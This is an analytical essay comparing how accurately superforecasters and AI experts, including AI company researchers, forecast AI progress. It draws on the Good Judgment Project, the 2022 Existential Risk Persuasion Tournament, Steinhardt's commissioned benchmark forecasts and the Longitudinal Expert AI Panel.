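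It is less clear which part of the course worked. The project asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. According to Kokotajlo, the only principle associated with significantly better forecasts was comparing the event with similar past events. He suspects this may be because questions with a good set of past cases are easier. If so, the technique may help less on AI questions with few precedents.

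### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's decomposition separates calibration error from resolution but doesn't explain what causes either. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, propose a model that looks for the causes. It assumes that an event happens if some hidden, normally distributed quantity is high enough, and that each forecaster sees an imperfect signal of this quantity. Three properties of the signal determine how accurate the forecaster is:

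- Bias is a constant shift, which makes the forecaster's probabilities too high or too low in general.
- Information is the part of the signal's variation that follows the hidden quantity, and so helps to predict the outcome.
- Noise is the rest of the variation. A forecaster who says 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday without learning anything has added noise.

Noise worsens both calibration and resolution. It pushes forecasts further apart than the forecaster's information justifies, which looks like overconfidence, and it makes the forecasts less useful for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

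In the model's analysis of the Good Judgment Project's data, noise played a larger role than the researchers had expected. Slides from INSEAD (2023), where Satopää works, report that training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although the project hadn't designed it to do so. Putting forecasters in teams and grouping the best forecasters together reduced noise too, but also reduced bias and added information. Bias mattered more soon after a question opened and information mattered more near its close, while noise reduction was important throughout. How much of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise therefore depends on how far ahead they were forecasting.

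These shares are estimates from a model and don't exactly reproduce the observed scores. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the same method to compare language models trained with different scoring rules. The improvement the model implied differed from the observed improvement by about one to two percentage points of the original Brier score. The paper also found that training on the Brier score improved forecasts mostly by adding information, while training on the log score did comparatively more to reduce noise.

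An example shows how the three parts could affect AI company researchers' scores. Suppose half of a set of AI milestones have an 80% chance of happening and the other half have a 40% chance. A superforecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart says 60% every time and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A researcher who gives each milestone the right probability has an expected score of 0.20. If the researcher's forecasts are all 20 percentage points too high, the expected score rises by 0.2², or 0.04, which cancels the advantage over the superforecaster. Random scatter with a standard deviation of 20 points raises it by the same amount, as does a combination of bias and scatter of about 14 points each.

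Company staff are likely to have more information about near-term AI progress than superforecasters, but also more bias or noise. The extra information would come from seeing systems before their release, and the extra noise from having little practice at stating probabilities. To test this, a study would have to ask both groups the same questions, with "yes" always meaning faster progress. Bias would appear as errors that lean in one direction. If averaging forecasts improved the staff's score much more than the superforecasters', noise would be the likely reason, because Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Disagreement among the staff wouldn't be enough to show noise, since colleagues may disagree because they know different things.

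### How AI experts get into studies

Studies of AI experts invite people or accept volunteers, and rarely ask for a forecasting record. One reason is that selecting people for forecasting skill requires a large pool. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) notes that finding elite forecasters takes thousands of participants answering hundreds of questions over several years. Murphy and colleagues' industry search produced 57 panelists, so the top 2% would be one person.

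Most comparisons therefore set the best forecasters from a large pool of generalists against all the experts who agreed to take part. In the Good Judgment table, superforecasters' scores were a third or more below those of trained teams from the same pool (lower is better), which suggests how much this selection favors the generalists. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. If selection helped nearly as much there as it did on geopolitical questions, the experts would probably have beaten unselected generalists, and subject knowledge would be more valuable than the tie suggests. The unequal selection doesn't matter to someone choosing whose forecast to use, because superforecasters are available, while experts chosen for their forecasting record mostly aren't.

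Experts also select themselves by choosing whether to take part. For a study published in 2005, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, mainly on political and economic events. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the experts were wary and cooperated only after he promised them anonymity. Experts willing to have their forecasts scored may well be more careful with probabilities, or more confident in their record, than colleagues who refuse. If so, studies overestimate how well calibrated AI experts are as a profession. But the bias could go the other way if the company researchers with the best information decline because they can't discuss unreleased systems. Organizers could get some idea of the bias's direction by inviting everyone in a few research groups and comparing those who answered at once with those who needed several reminders.

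Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 2005 study, which people often cite as proof that experts can't forecast because its participants were overconfident and often did no better than simple statistical models. The study had no public winners or losers and gave experts little reason to try their hardest, whereas the IARPA tournament set out to find the best performance people could achieve. The 2005 study also found that experts who disliked leaving questions open were especially likely to exaggerate their accuracy on longer-range forecasts within their own field, which may still apply to AI companies.

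### From geopolitics to AI

Kokotajlo reports that people who forecast geopolitical events accurately for one region, question format or time span tended to be accurate on the others, and that a single factor explained much of the variation. He thinks the skills involved look like general ways of finding the truth. But he notes that the questions were mainly about geopolitical events at most a few years away, so the results don't directly show how well anyone can predict advanced AI.

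There is also reason to expect superforecasters to be somewhat less accurate on AI than on geopolitics. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* found that political knowledge was one of the main predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Superforecasters chosen for their accuracy on geopolitics were therefore chosen partly for their political knowledge, which helps little with questions about coding benchmarks. They can read about AI, though, and the project's superforecasters were unusually willing to do that kind of work.

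Some habits that work in geopolitics may make forecasts less accurate. Mellers and colleagues describe a 2011 question about whether a clash involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the historical rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the deadline approached. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had a Brier score of 0.72 on this question, slightly worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone.

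Forecasters are right to lower an event's probability as its deadline approaches if the event is equally likely in every month, so one surprise doesn't show that the method is wrong. But if AI systems are improving, a milestone can become more likely each month, and a forecaster who lowers the probability at the usual rate will end up with a forecast that is too low. The advice not to predict too much change could also lead forecasters to underestimate AI progress. However, the training also taught people to extend trends in continuous quantities, which is a sensible way to forecast benchmark scores. Superforecasters may rely on different habits for different questions, so they may be better at predicting next year's score than at predicting whether something will happen for the first time. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that falling hardware prices are fairly easy to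 predict and that the arrival of new technologies is very hard to predict.

There is little direct evidence on whether forecasting skill transfers to technology questions. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions one case, CSET Foretell, a tournament on technology and security run by a Georgetown University research centre. A team that included one of the essay's authors had a relative Brier score four times better than the team of "top forecasters". This is a single result, reported by someone on the winning side, but it shows that a team chosen as top forecasters can lose to another team in a new contest.

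It would be safer to choose forecasters for AI questions by their record on AI questions. Metaculus goes some way towards this by paying people who did well in its earlier tournaments to provide a human baseline for AI forecasting systems (Lu, 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*). Their record is more recent than the Good Judgment Project's, but it isn't specific to AI because the tournaments cover many subjects.

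### People in both groups, and training for experts

Some people have both a strong forecasting record and technical knowledge of AI. Superforecasters have varied jobs. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* mentions a plumber and a professor of mathematics, and a superforecaster could also work at an AI company. If a study has to put such people in one group, the comparison becomes harder to interpret, because they bring either some inside knowledge to the superforecasters or some proven forecasting skill to the experts.

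It would be more informative to compare people with only AI knowledge, only a strong forecasting record, both, or neither. This would show how much each contributes to accuracy and whether having both helps more than their separate effects combined. There may be too few people with both for a precise answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) instead considers mixed teams of generalists and specialists, but leaves the right mixture as an open question.

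AI experts could also be trained to forecast. An hour of instruction would probably help AI company researchers a little, because it helped participants in the Good Judgment Project's trials, who were also well educated, and the benefit lasted for months. However, those trials were about geopolitics, and the participants had volunteered to forecast. Chang and colleagues' review of earlier research found that telling people about their biases is the least effective way to correct those biases. Repeated feedback has worked better. Mellers and colleagues point out that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors are all well calibrated, and that they all learn quickly and unambiguously whether they were right.

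AI company researchers could get similar feedback by writing down a probability before each training run or benchmark test. This would give them far more forecasts to check against outcomes than a yearly survey does, although being calibrated about next week's experiment doesn't guarantee calibration about the next two years. If the Good Judgment results carry over, an hour's course would mainly reduce noise in their forecasts, so if the researchers all overestimated the probability of progress by 20 percentage points, their forecasts would still be about 20 points too high after the course.

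## Tournaments and commissioned forecasts

Most of the resolved questions that let us compare knowledge of AI with forecasting skill come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and the series of forecasts Steinhardt commissioned in 2021. Nearly everyone in both projects underestimated language models at some point. In the tournament, the superforecasters underestimated them by more than the experts did.

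### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) instead reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had earned that status in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. The organisers looked for experts in academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

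The institute does not seem to have published how many of its AI experts worked at AI companies. When a reader asked about the biorisk experts, the organisers replied that they could not give participants' institutions and roles for confidentiality reasons. At least one participant withdrew from the MMLU question because they had inside information, but that person could have been either an expert or a superforecaster. The tournament's results therefore describe AI experts, an unknown share of whom were AI company researchers.

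The experts were also not typical of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the tournament report showing that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about advanced AI, so these experts may have expected faster progress than AI researchers in general. However, the participants most and least worried about AI risk agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, although they were far apart on the risk itself, which suggests that this didn't matter much for near-term questions.

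Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them into teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. Next, they merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of discussion and revision. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

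The organisers offered money for accuracy and prizes for well-argued written explanations. Nobody will know the answers to questions about 2050 or 2100 for decades, so for those the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting what other participants will forecast. Reciprocal scoring doesn't affect the results below, which all compare forecasts with real outcomes.

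*The Returns to Science* counts 59 questions and the institute counts 172, presumably because the institute treats each target date as a separate question. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, defined the short term as less than three years. For the MATH benchmark, participants gave percentiles for the best score in 2024 and in 2030. For the Olympiad they gave a range of years, and for some events they gave probabilities, such as the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

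In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, said the team spent about six months of preparation on definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. He also pointed out that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%. That evidence may not apply to the AI results, because the superforecasters gave three of the four main AI outcomes less than 10%.

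Participants had trouble with small probabilities. Hadshar notes that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower, because that period includes the years to 2070. If forecasters can't reliably tell 3% from 4%, they may also have trouble telling 2% from 5%.

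According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute judgement, and the two groups would converge, but the plan failed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some of the disagreement about AI therefore remained after each group had seen the other's arguments.

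However, participants' accounts suggest that the discussion was poorer than the design implies. One wrote that a single early forecast on pandemics took about 90 minutes, that feedback often arrived more than a week later, and that teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another wanted to set up calls to examine disagreements properly. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A superforecaster who wanted an AI expert's views may often have had only a few hasty notes to learn from.

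### An overall tie

In September 2025 the institute published its analysis of the 38 questions that had settled. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles if scores follow a normal distribution. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters.

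The questions separated good forecasters from bad ones. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. The tie between experts and superforecasters is therefore informative, at least for the mix of subjects the tournament covered.

Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. It reports the rules' results only for all subjects combined, so we don't know how the rules did on AI. But assuming no change must have done badly on AI benchmarks whose scores were rising quickly.

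Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest difference between groups. On a typical question from this set, asking many people therefore mattered more than asking the right kind of person. The medians may have been more accurate than the no-change rule, although the institute calls the evidence weak. They didn't outperform the trend rule, which needs no forecasters.

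### Four results on AI

The results were different for the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on each of three benchmarks and at the Olympiad. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks, tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
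| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, the superforecasters gave these outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, giving each outcome less than even odds, and the superforecasters underestimated it more in every case.

If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the last column (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). Just four questions would then give strong evidence for the experts' forecasts, with odds of about 65 to 1 in their favour, compared with 3.7 to 1 from the Olympiad alone.

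But the questions weren't independent. All four measured how well AI systems read and reason, and participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Anyone who underestimated how much language models would improve over the next two or three years would have forecast too low on all four. If both groups had learned the MATH result before answering the MMLU question, the superforecasters would surely have raised their MMLU forecast, possibly to about the experts' level, which would have brought the second ratio close to 1. If one surprise caused all four results, the evidence is about as strong as a single ratio from the table, between 2 and 4 to 1.

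The truth is probably somewhere in between. The three benchmarks could be counted as one surprise and the Olympiad, which came later and needed full solutions to new problems, as a second. The odds would then be between 8 and 13 to 1. This depends on a judgement about what counts as a separate surprise, which four results can't settle.

The same assumption affects how badly calibrated the two groups look. If the questions were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, all four events would happen about once in 32,000 tries, compared with once in 500 under the experts' probabilities. Both groups would look seriously miscalibrated. If the four events always happened together or not at all, the chance of all four could be as high as each group's lowest probability, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The superforecasters' result would still be bad,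 but the experts' would be unremarkable.

The way the benchmark forecasts were compared is another reason to regard 65 as too high. For the three benchmarks, the institute's figures appear to be the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the one achieved. When a question asks for a number, comparing how much probability each group put close to the actual score is fairer. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of equal width, the three benchmark ratios would fall to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4, and multiplying them by the Olympiad ratio would give 21 instead of 65. The experts' curves were probably a little narrower, which would raise the number again, but the choice of method alone can change the odds by a factor of three.

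Few AI experts may have answered these questions. Hadshar reports that only five to nine answered the tournament's questions about when AGI or other advanced AI would arrive, compared with about 30 superforecasters. In such a small group, one expert can noticeably change the median. Five experts forecast when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and the spread of their forecasts tripled over the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread fell by 42%. One or two experts changing their minds could explain the increase. If the benchmark questions drew similar numbers, a different handful of experts could easily have made the 21.4% and 25% in the table several points higher or lower.

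### How the tie and the gap fit together

The superforecasters did much worse on these AI questions and still tied overall, which was possible because these were only four of the 38 questions. If we treat each of the four results as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier penalty is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Averaged over all 38 questions, that difference is only 0.025. The superforecasters could make it up by doing slightly better on each of the other 34. For example, if those had been 34 events that didn't happen, forecasts of 2% from the superforecasters and 17% from the experts would have been enough. The institute used a different scoring method and many of the other questions asked for numbers, but the same reasoning applies.

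The experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters on the climate technology questions, but this time they were less accurate, which helped offset their better accuracy on other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

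In both fields the specialists expected faster change than the generalists, but they were more accurate only on AI. This weakens the case that AI experts did better because they understood AI. Specialists in both fields may have tended to expect rapid progress in their own subject, which happened to be right for AI between 2022 and 2025. Anyone with that tendency would have produced the same four ratios without special knowledge of language models.

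But the climate experts and the AI experts were different people, and two questions on climate, like four on AI, are a small sample. The AI experts also had specific reasons for their views. Hadshar's summary of the team discussions on AGI lists the arguments for an early arrival, including that AI systems might continue to improve predictably as developers made them larger. The counterargument was that relying on recent progress gave too much weight to the last few years. That was a reasonable caution for a generalist who couldn't tell whether the latest improvements would continue, but less so for someone who knew why the models were improving.

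A larger set of AI questions could show whether experts were knowledgeable or just optimistic if it included some on which progress was slower than expected. Only experts who understood the field would give those milestones lower probabilities. Steinhardt's series, which started a year before the tournament, included one such question.

### Steinhardt's first round

In August 2021, Hypermind's forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The others were Something Something v2, which tests recognition of actions in videos, and a robustness test, which measured how often a vision system still recognised images altered to fool it. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the outcomes.

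| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robustness to altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the forecasts were calibrated and the results independent, two or more of the four results would fall outside their intervals about 5% of the time. The forecasters were surprised mainly by language models, and they overestimated progress on robustness.

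The size of the error in the MATH forecast depended partly on timing. Google announced Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical text, on the day the question closed, and it raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Steinhardt says he was told that the timing was a coincidence. The forecasters' longer-range predictions were too low regardless of the closing date. In 2021 they had predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so Minerva almost reached their 2025 forecast three years early.

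Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless or unskilled. He had offered $5,000 per benchmark, shared among 60 to 70 people over four yearly questions, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide their forecasts could be. Neither the small prizes nor this limit explains the whole miss. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, estimated a 90% chance that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. For MMLU, he estimated a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have included the result.

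Steinhardt had also paid a group called Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. He chose the group for its track record and its interest in AI, and it used software that allowed any distribution. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning the group had thought it about 75% likely that the best score would still be lower four years after Minerva. It is hard to attribute such a low forecast to a lack of effort, since the forecasters were experienced and well paid.

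Steinhardt concluded that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters, because he thought they expected slower progress than he did. The Hypermind forecasts had themselves surprised him by how much progress they predicted, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50% on MATH. Someone had told his research group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do. However, he had no recorded forecasts from other researchers, and he invited those who disagreed to register predictions for the following year.

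Secondary accounts have since reported this guess as a result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the Hypermind participants as "professional superforecasters" and says that experts underpredicted progress even more. It makes this claim right after giving the 2023 results, although Steinhardt had reversed his view of the experts by then. The "superforecasters" label is also doubtful. When Steinhardt called Lifland a superforecaster in the first review, Lifland replied that he wasn't one in the trademarked sense.

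### Steinhardt's second round

On 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after Minerva, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at his 66th, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. Both results fell inside his 50% intervals, which would happen a quarter of the time if each had an independent 50% chance of doing so.

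On the same date, the Metaculus crowd made forecasts very similar to Steinhardt's but a little higher, and he judged them slightly better overall. Hypermind's forecasters had four weeks longer, until 14 August, and could read his post. Their median for MMLU was still 72.5%, which Steinhardt had already criticised as too low because simply combining two existing systems should have given about 74%. The MMLU result was far outside their range. On MATH, Hypermind's forecast was better than Steinhardt's because its range was narrower.

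His MMLU criticism shows how technical knowledge can help a forecaster. He could see that nobody had yet combined two published improvements, and estimate the effect of combining them. He forecast MATH in a similar way, by listing possible improvements and estimating how much each would add. Most of those he listed happened. But he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data, which improves them further, and that the next record might come from a system trained on less mathematics than Minerva.

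The rules for settling the question helped Steinhardt too. The paper that set the 2023 record on MATH also reported a method that added about ten points, but the rules excluded that method because of its training data. If it had counted, the result would have been about 80%, and he would probably have underestimated progress on both benchmarks.

Steinhardt then ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level in first place, followed by the 2022 tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and finally the Hypermind forecasters. This ranking, made two years before the institute scored the tournament, is the source of the view that AI experts did better than superforecasters on benchmarks. Like his own record, it rests on only two benchmarks. He also ranked himself, although he had registered his forecasts publicly in advance. Because he is an academic, his own success is little evidence of how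 well AI company researchers forecast.

The largest problem is that the tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023, so Steinhardt couldn't compare its forecasts with results. He compared them instead with Metaculus's August 2023 predictions for 2024. These were a sensible substitute because the Metaculus crowd had an extra year of information by then, but they weren't neutral because Metaculus was one of the groups in his ranking.

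The tournament's forecasts looked too low compared with Metaculus's. According to Metaculus, there was a 25% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the best MMLU score would be. For the AI experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. All four would have been 5% if the tournament's forecasts had matched Metaculus's.

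The experts did better than the superforecasters here because their forecasts were higher, even though the gap between their median and their 95th percentile was smaller. For MATH in 2024, the AI experts had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's median was almost the same, at 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, and Metaculus gave a 7% chance of a higher score. He attributed the difference mainly to practice, since most novice forecasters don't realise how wide a 95% interval has to be. On this reading, the experts knew roughly where scores were heading but were too sure of it, as one would expect from people with good information and little training in forecasting.

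The institute's later figures suggest that the actual MATH and MMLU scores were below both groups' 95th percentiles. By those figures, the superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to a MATH score at least as high as the actual one and a 7.2% chance to an MMLU score at least as high as the actual one, so both results were only narrowly within their range. The experts gave 21.4% and 25%, which left a wider margin. The MMLU score had about an even chance of exceeding the superforecasters' range but appears to have stayed within it, although their medians were still too low.

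Steinhardt also found that the superforecasters' first forecasts for the MATH record in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%. Minerva had scored 50.3% at about the time participants were submitting these forecasts. The superforecasters had evidently missed this result, since people who knew about it would hardly have been 95% sure that the record would rise by less than five points in two years. They raised their forecasts a great deal by the final stage. The AI experts' first forecasts weren't nearly as low.

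Steinhardt suggested that the superforecasters may have run out of time in the first stage, or that the experts may have done better only because they heard about Minerva sooner. He still took the low forecasts as a sign of poor intuitions about AI, because the superforecasters had thought a jump like Minerva's very unlikely. That criticism is fair, but it applies to almost everyone, including the Hypermind forecasters, Samotsvety and Steinhardt himself, none of whom predicted the jump.

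By the end of October, everyone had had four months to learn about Minerva, but the superforecasters still gave the eventual MATH result less than half the probability that the experts did. This suggests that the experts' main advantage wasn't hearing the news first. Some tournament participants had found Steinhardt's first review, and one team cited the 50.3% result in its notes as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Either the superforecasters gave the same news less weight, or the experts knew something that they hadn't managed to pass on.

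### What happened in 2024 and 2025

No similar review of the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 seems to have been published, but the outcomes for MATH are available. The record at the end of 2024, which Barnett (2021) asked about on Metaculus in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, was 94.8%. By 2025 the best reported scores were above 97%, though on a 500-problem subset of the benchmark. Hypermind's forecasters had predicted 31% for mid-2024 and 52% for mid-2025. For MATH, the error grew with the forecast horizon until scores were close to 100%.

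The Metaculus page shows a community forecast of 95% next to the result of 94.8%. The question stayed open until 1 January 2025, so the forecast is probably the crowd's last estimate, and its accuracy isn't evidence of great foresight. A fair comparison with the 2022 tournament would use the Metaculus forecast from October 2022. The tournament also seems to have used a different result. Its AI experts put their 95th percentile at 95%, so they would have given a score of 94.8% or more only a little over a 5% chance. The institute's figure of 21.4% implies that it settled the question on a lower score, presumably from earlier in 2024.

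Even so, simple extrapolation would have worked on MATH once yearly gains became steadier. In August 2021, forecasters had no trend from which to predict a jump from 7% to 50%. Immediately after Minerva, extending the past year's gain of 43 points for two more years would have given an impossible score of 136%. But the record rose by 19 points from June 2022 to June 2023, and by another 25 over the next 18 months, or about 17 a year. Someone who extended the previous year's trend in June 2023 would have predicted 98.5% for the end of 2024, less than four points too high.

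Forecasters may therefore differ most around jumps, when they must decide whether a surprising result starts a new trend. In another example, Metaculus's estimate for an AI gold medal at the Olympiad moved from about ten years away to about seven after Minerva, which one commenter on Steinhardt's first review described as a large change. The estimate moved in the right direction, but the new estimate of 2029 was still four years too late.

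MATH can't provide much more evidence, because the best systems score above 95%. Nearly every forecaster will predict a number between 95% and 100%, and the differences will be too small to matter. The tournament's next large group of questions settles in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, a larger ratio than any of the four so far. But only five AI experts answered the question, and a forecast made eight years ahead is a poor guide to accuracy over three years.

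## The panel that surveys industry experts and superforecasters together

The Forecasting Research Institute started its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. The panel should eventually include far more near-term questions about AI than the 2022 tournament did. The institute doesn't seem to have published a comparison of the groups' accuracy yet, so for now we mostly have their forecasts and a few questions whose answers are known or nearly known.

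### Who joined

At launch the panel had 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry experts and 68 economists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, 20 of the industry experts were at five leading companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. These 20 are the panel's closest match to a sample of AI company researchers, but they are grouped by employer, so some may not do technical work.

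They barely affect the results for experts as a whole. Even if all 20 gave higher forecasts than everyone else, the median forecast of all 339 experts would only rise to the 53rd percentile of the other experts' forecasts.

Industry experts were also the hardest to recruit. Murphy and colleagues listed 1,640 people in industry, and 57 of them (3.5%) completed at least one survey. The share was 8.5% for computer scientists and economists and 11% for policy staff. The institute drew random samples from some of its larger sources, so a few people on the lists may never have received an invitation. It invited 67 superforecasters, and about 60 joined.

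To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues give more weight to the kinds of experts who were less likely to respond, and they report that their main conclusions stay the same. But they can only weight by characteristics they can observe. If the people training the newest models are too busy to take part, or their employers discourage it, giving other industry experts more weight won't supply what the missing people know.

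### Questions, effort and pay

Each survey, or wave, has a theme, such as robotics or AI research and development. For some questions, panelists give the probability of an event or the year in which it will happen. For others, they forecast a quantity at several dates, such as the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, often giving their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Those percentiles can't show whether panelists judge 5% chances well, which matters for surprises like the Olympiad gold medal.

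The rules for resolving a question can exclude events that seem to satisfy it. In the ninth wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models shortly after the survey closed. The order didn't count because the models were already public and the question covered only initial releases.

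Panelists also see background information and, where possible, a recent value of the quantity. This saves time, but a wrong value can mislead every group. The institute gave panelists a value of 2% for the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, taken from an early version of a paper. A later version estimated about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the first figure but little more than four times the second. If that forecast turns out too low, the cause may be the starting value rather than the experts' view of AI.

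Accuracy affects both groups' pay, but superforecasters put in more work. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert. Superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their explanations, compared with 25% for experts. If superforecasters prove better calibrated, the extra time could be one reason.

From the second year, the institute will repeat some questions, and panelists will learn how accurate they have been as questions resolve. They can also read the other groups' forecasts whenever the institute publishes a wave, so if experts and superforecasters agree in later waves, it may be partly because they have read each other's answers.

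### Industry experts compared with superforecasters

The published summaries compare the four kinds of expert with one another and compare superforecasters with all experts combined, but they rarely compare industry experts directly with superforecasters.

In the first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, on questions where one answer clearly meant more AI progress. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%. Chance would produce about 20, and the institute treats 32 as close to that. The comparisons overlap, so it is hard to tell whether the excess is meaningful. Either way, the industry experts didn't stand out as expecting faster progress, though their employers' public statements might have suggested they would.

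Superforecasters' predictions did not differ statistically from those of the experts as a whole on 69% of forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on 26% and more on 4%. Most of the published results from these waves are for 2030 or 2040, so they are of little use for assessing forecasts up to three years ahead.

These tests could also have missed fairly large differences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 57 industry experts and 58 superforecasters among its respondents. If individual forecasts follow a normal distribution, the medians of two groups that size must differ by nearly half a standard deviation to be significant at the usual 5% level. For the 20 people at leading companies, the difference from the superforecasters must be nearly two thirds of a standard deviation. AI company researchers' forecasts about next year's models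 could well differ from superforecasters' by less than that, but by enough to matter for planning.

In the results below, "experts" therefore means all the experts on the panel, most of whom do not work in industry.

### Two benchmark forecasts that were too low

The fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. One question asked for the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The question can't resolve below 33%, so the experts' median for 2026 was at least 19 percentage points too low, and AI reached the score they expected for the end of 2030 about five years early.

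The benchmark's operators keep changing the problems, and later sets may be harder or easier. The sets are also small. A commenter on the institute's post noted that this one had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so it was about three problems too low.

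Luck can easily account for part of a miss that size. A system that solves 20% of such problems in the long run will solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The question also counts the best score by any system, so many systems have a chance to get lucky. A careful forecaster would have raised the forecast for that reason. The result is good evidence that the experts' median was too low for the question as written, but weaker evidence that they underestimated how quickly AI was improving at programming.

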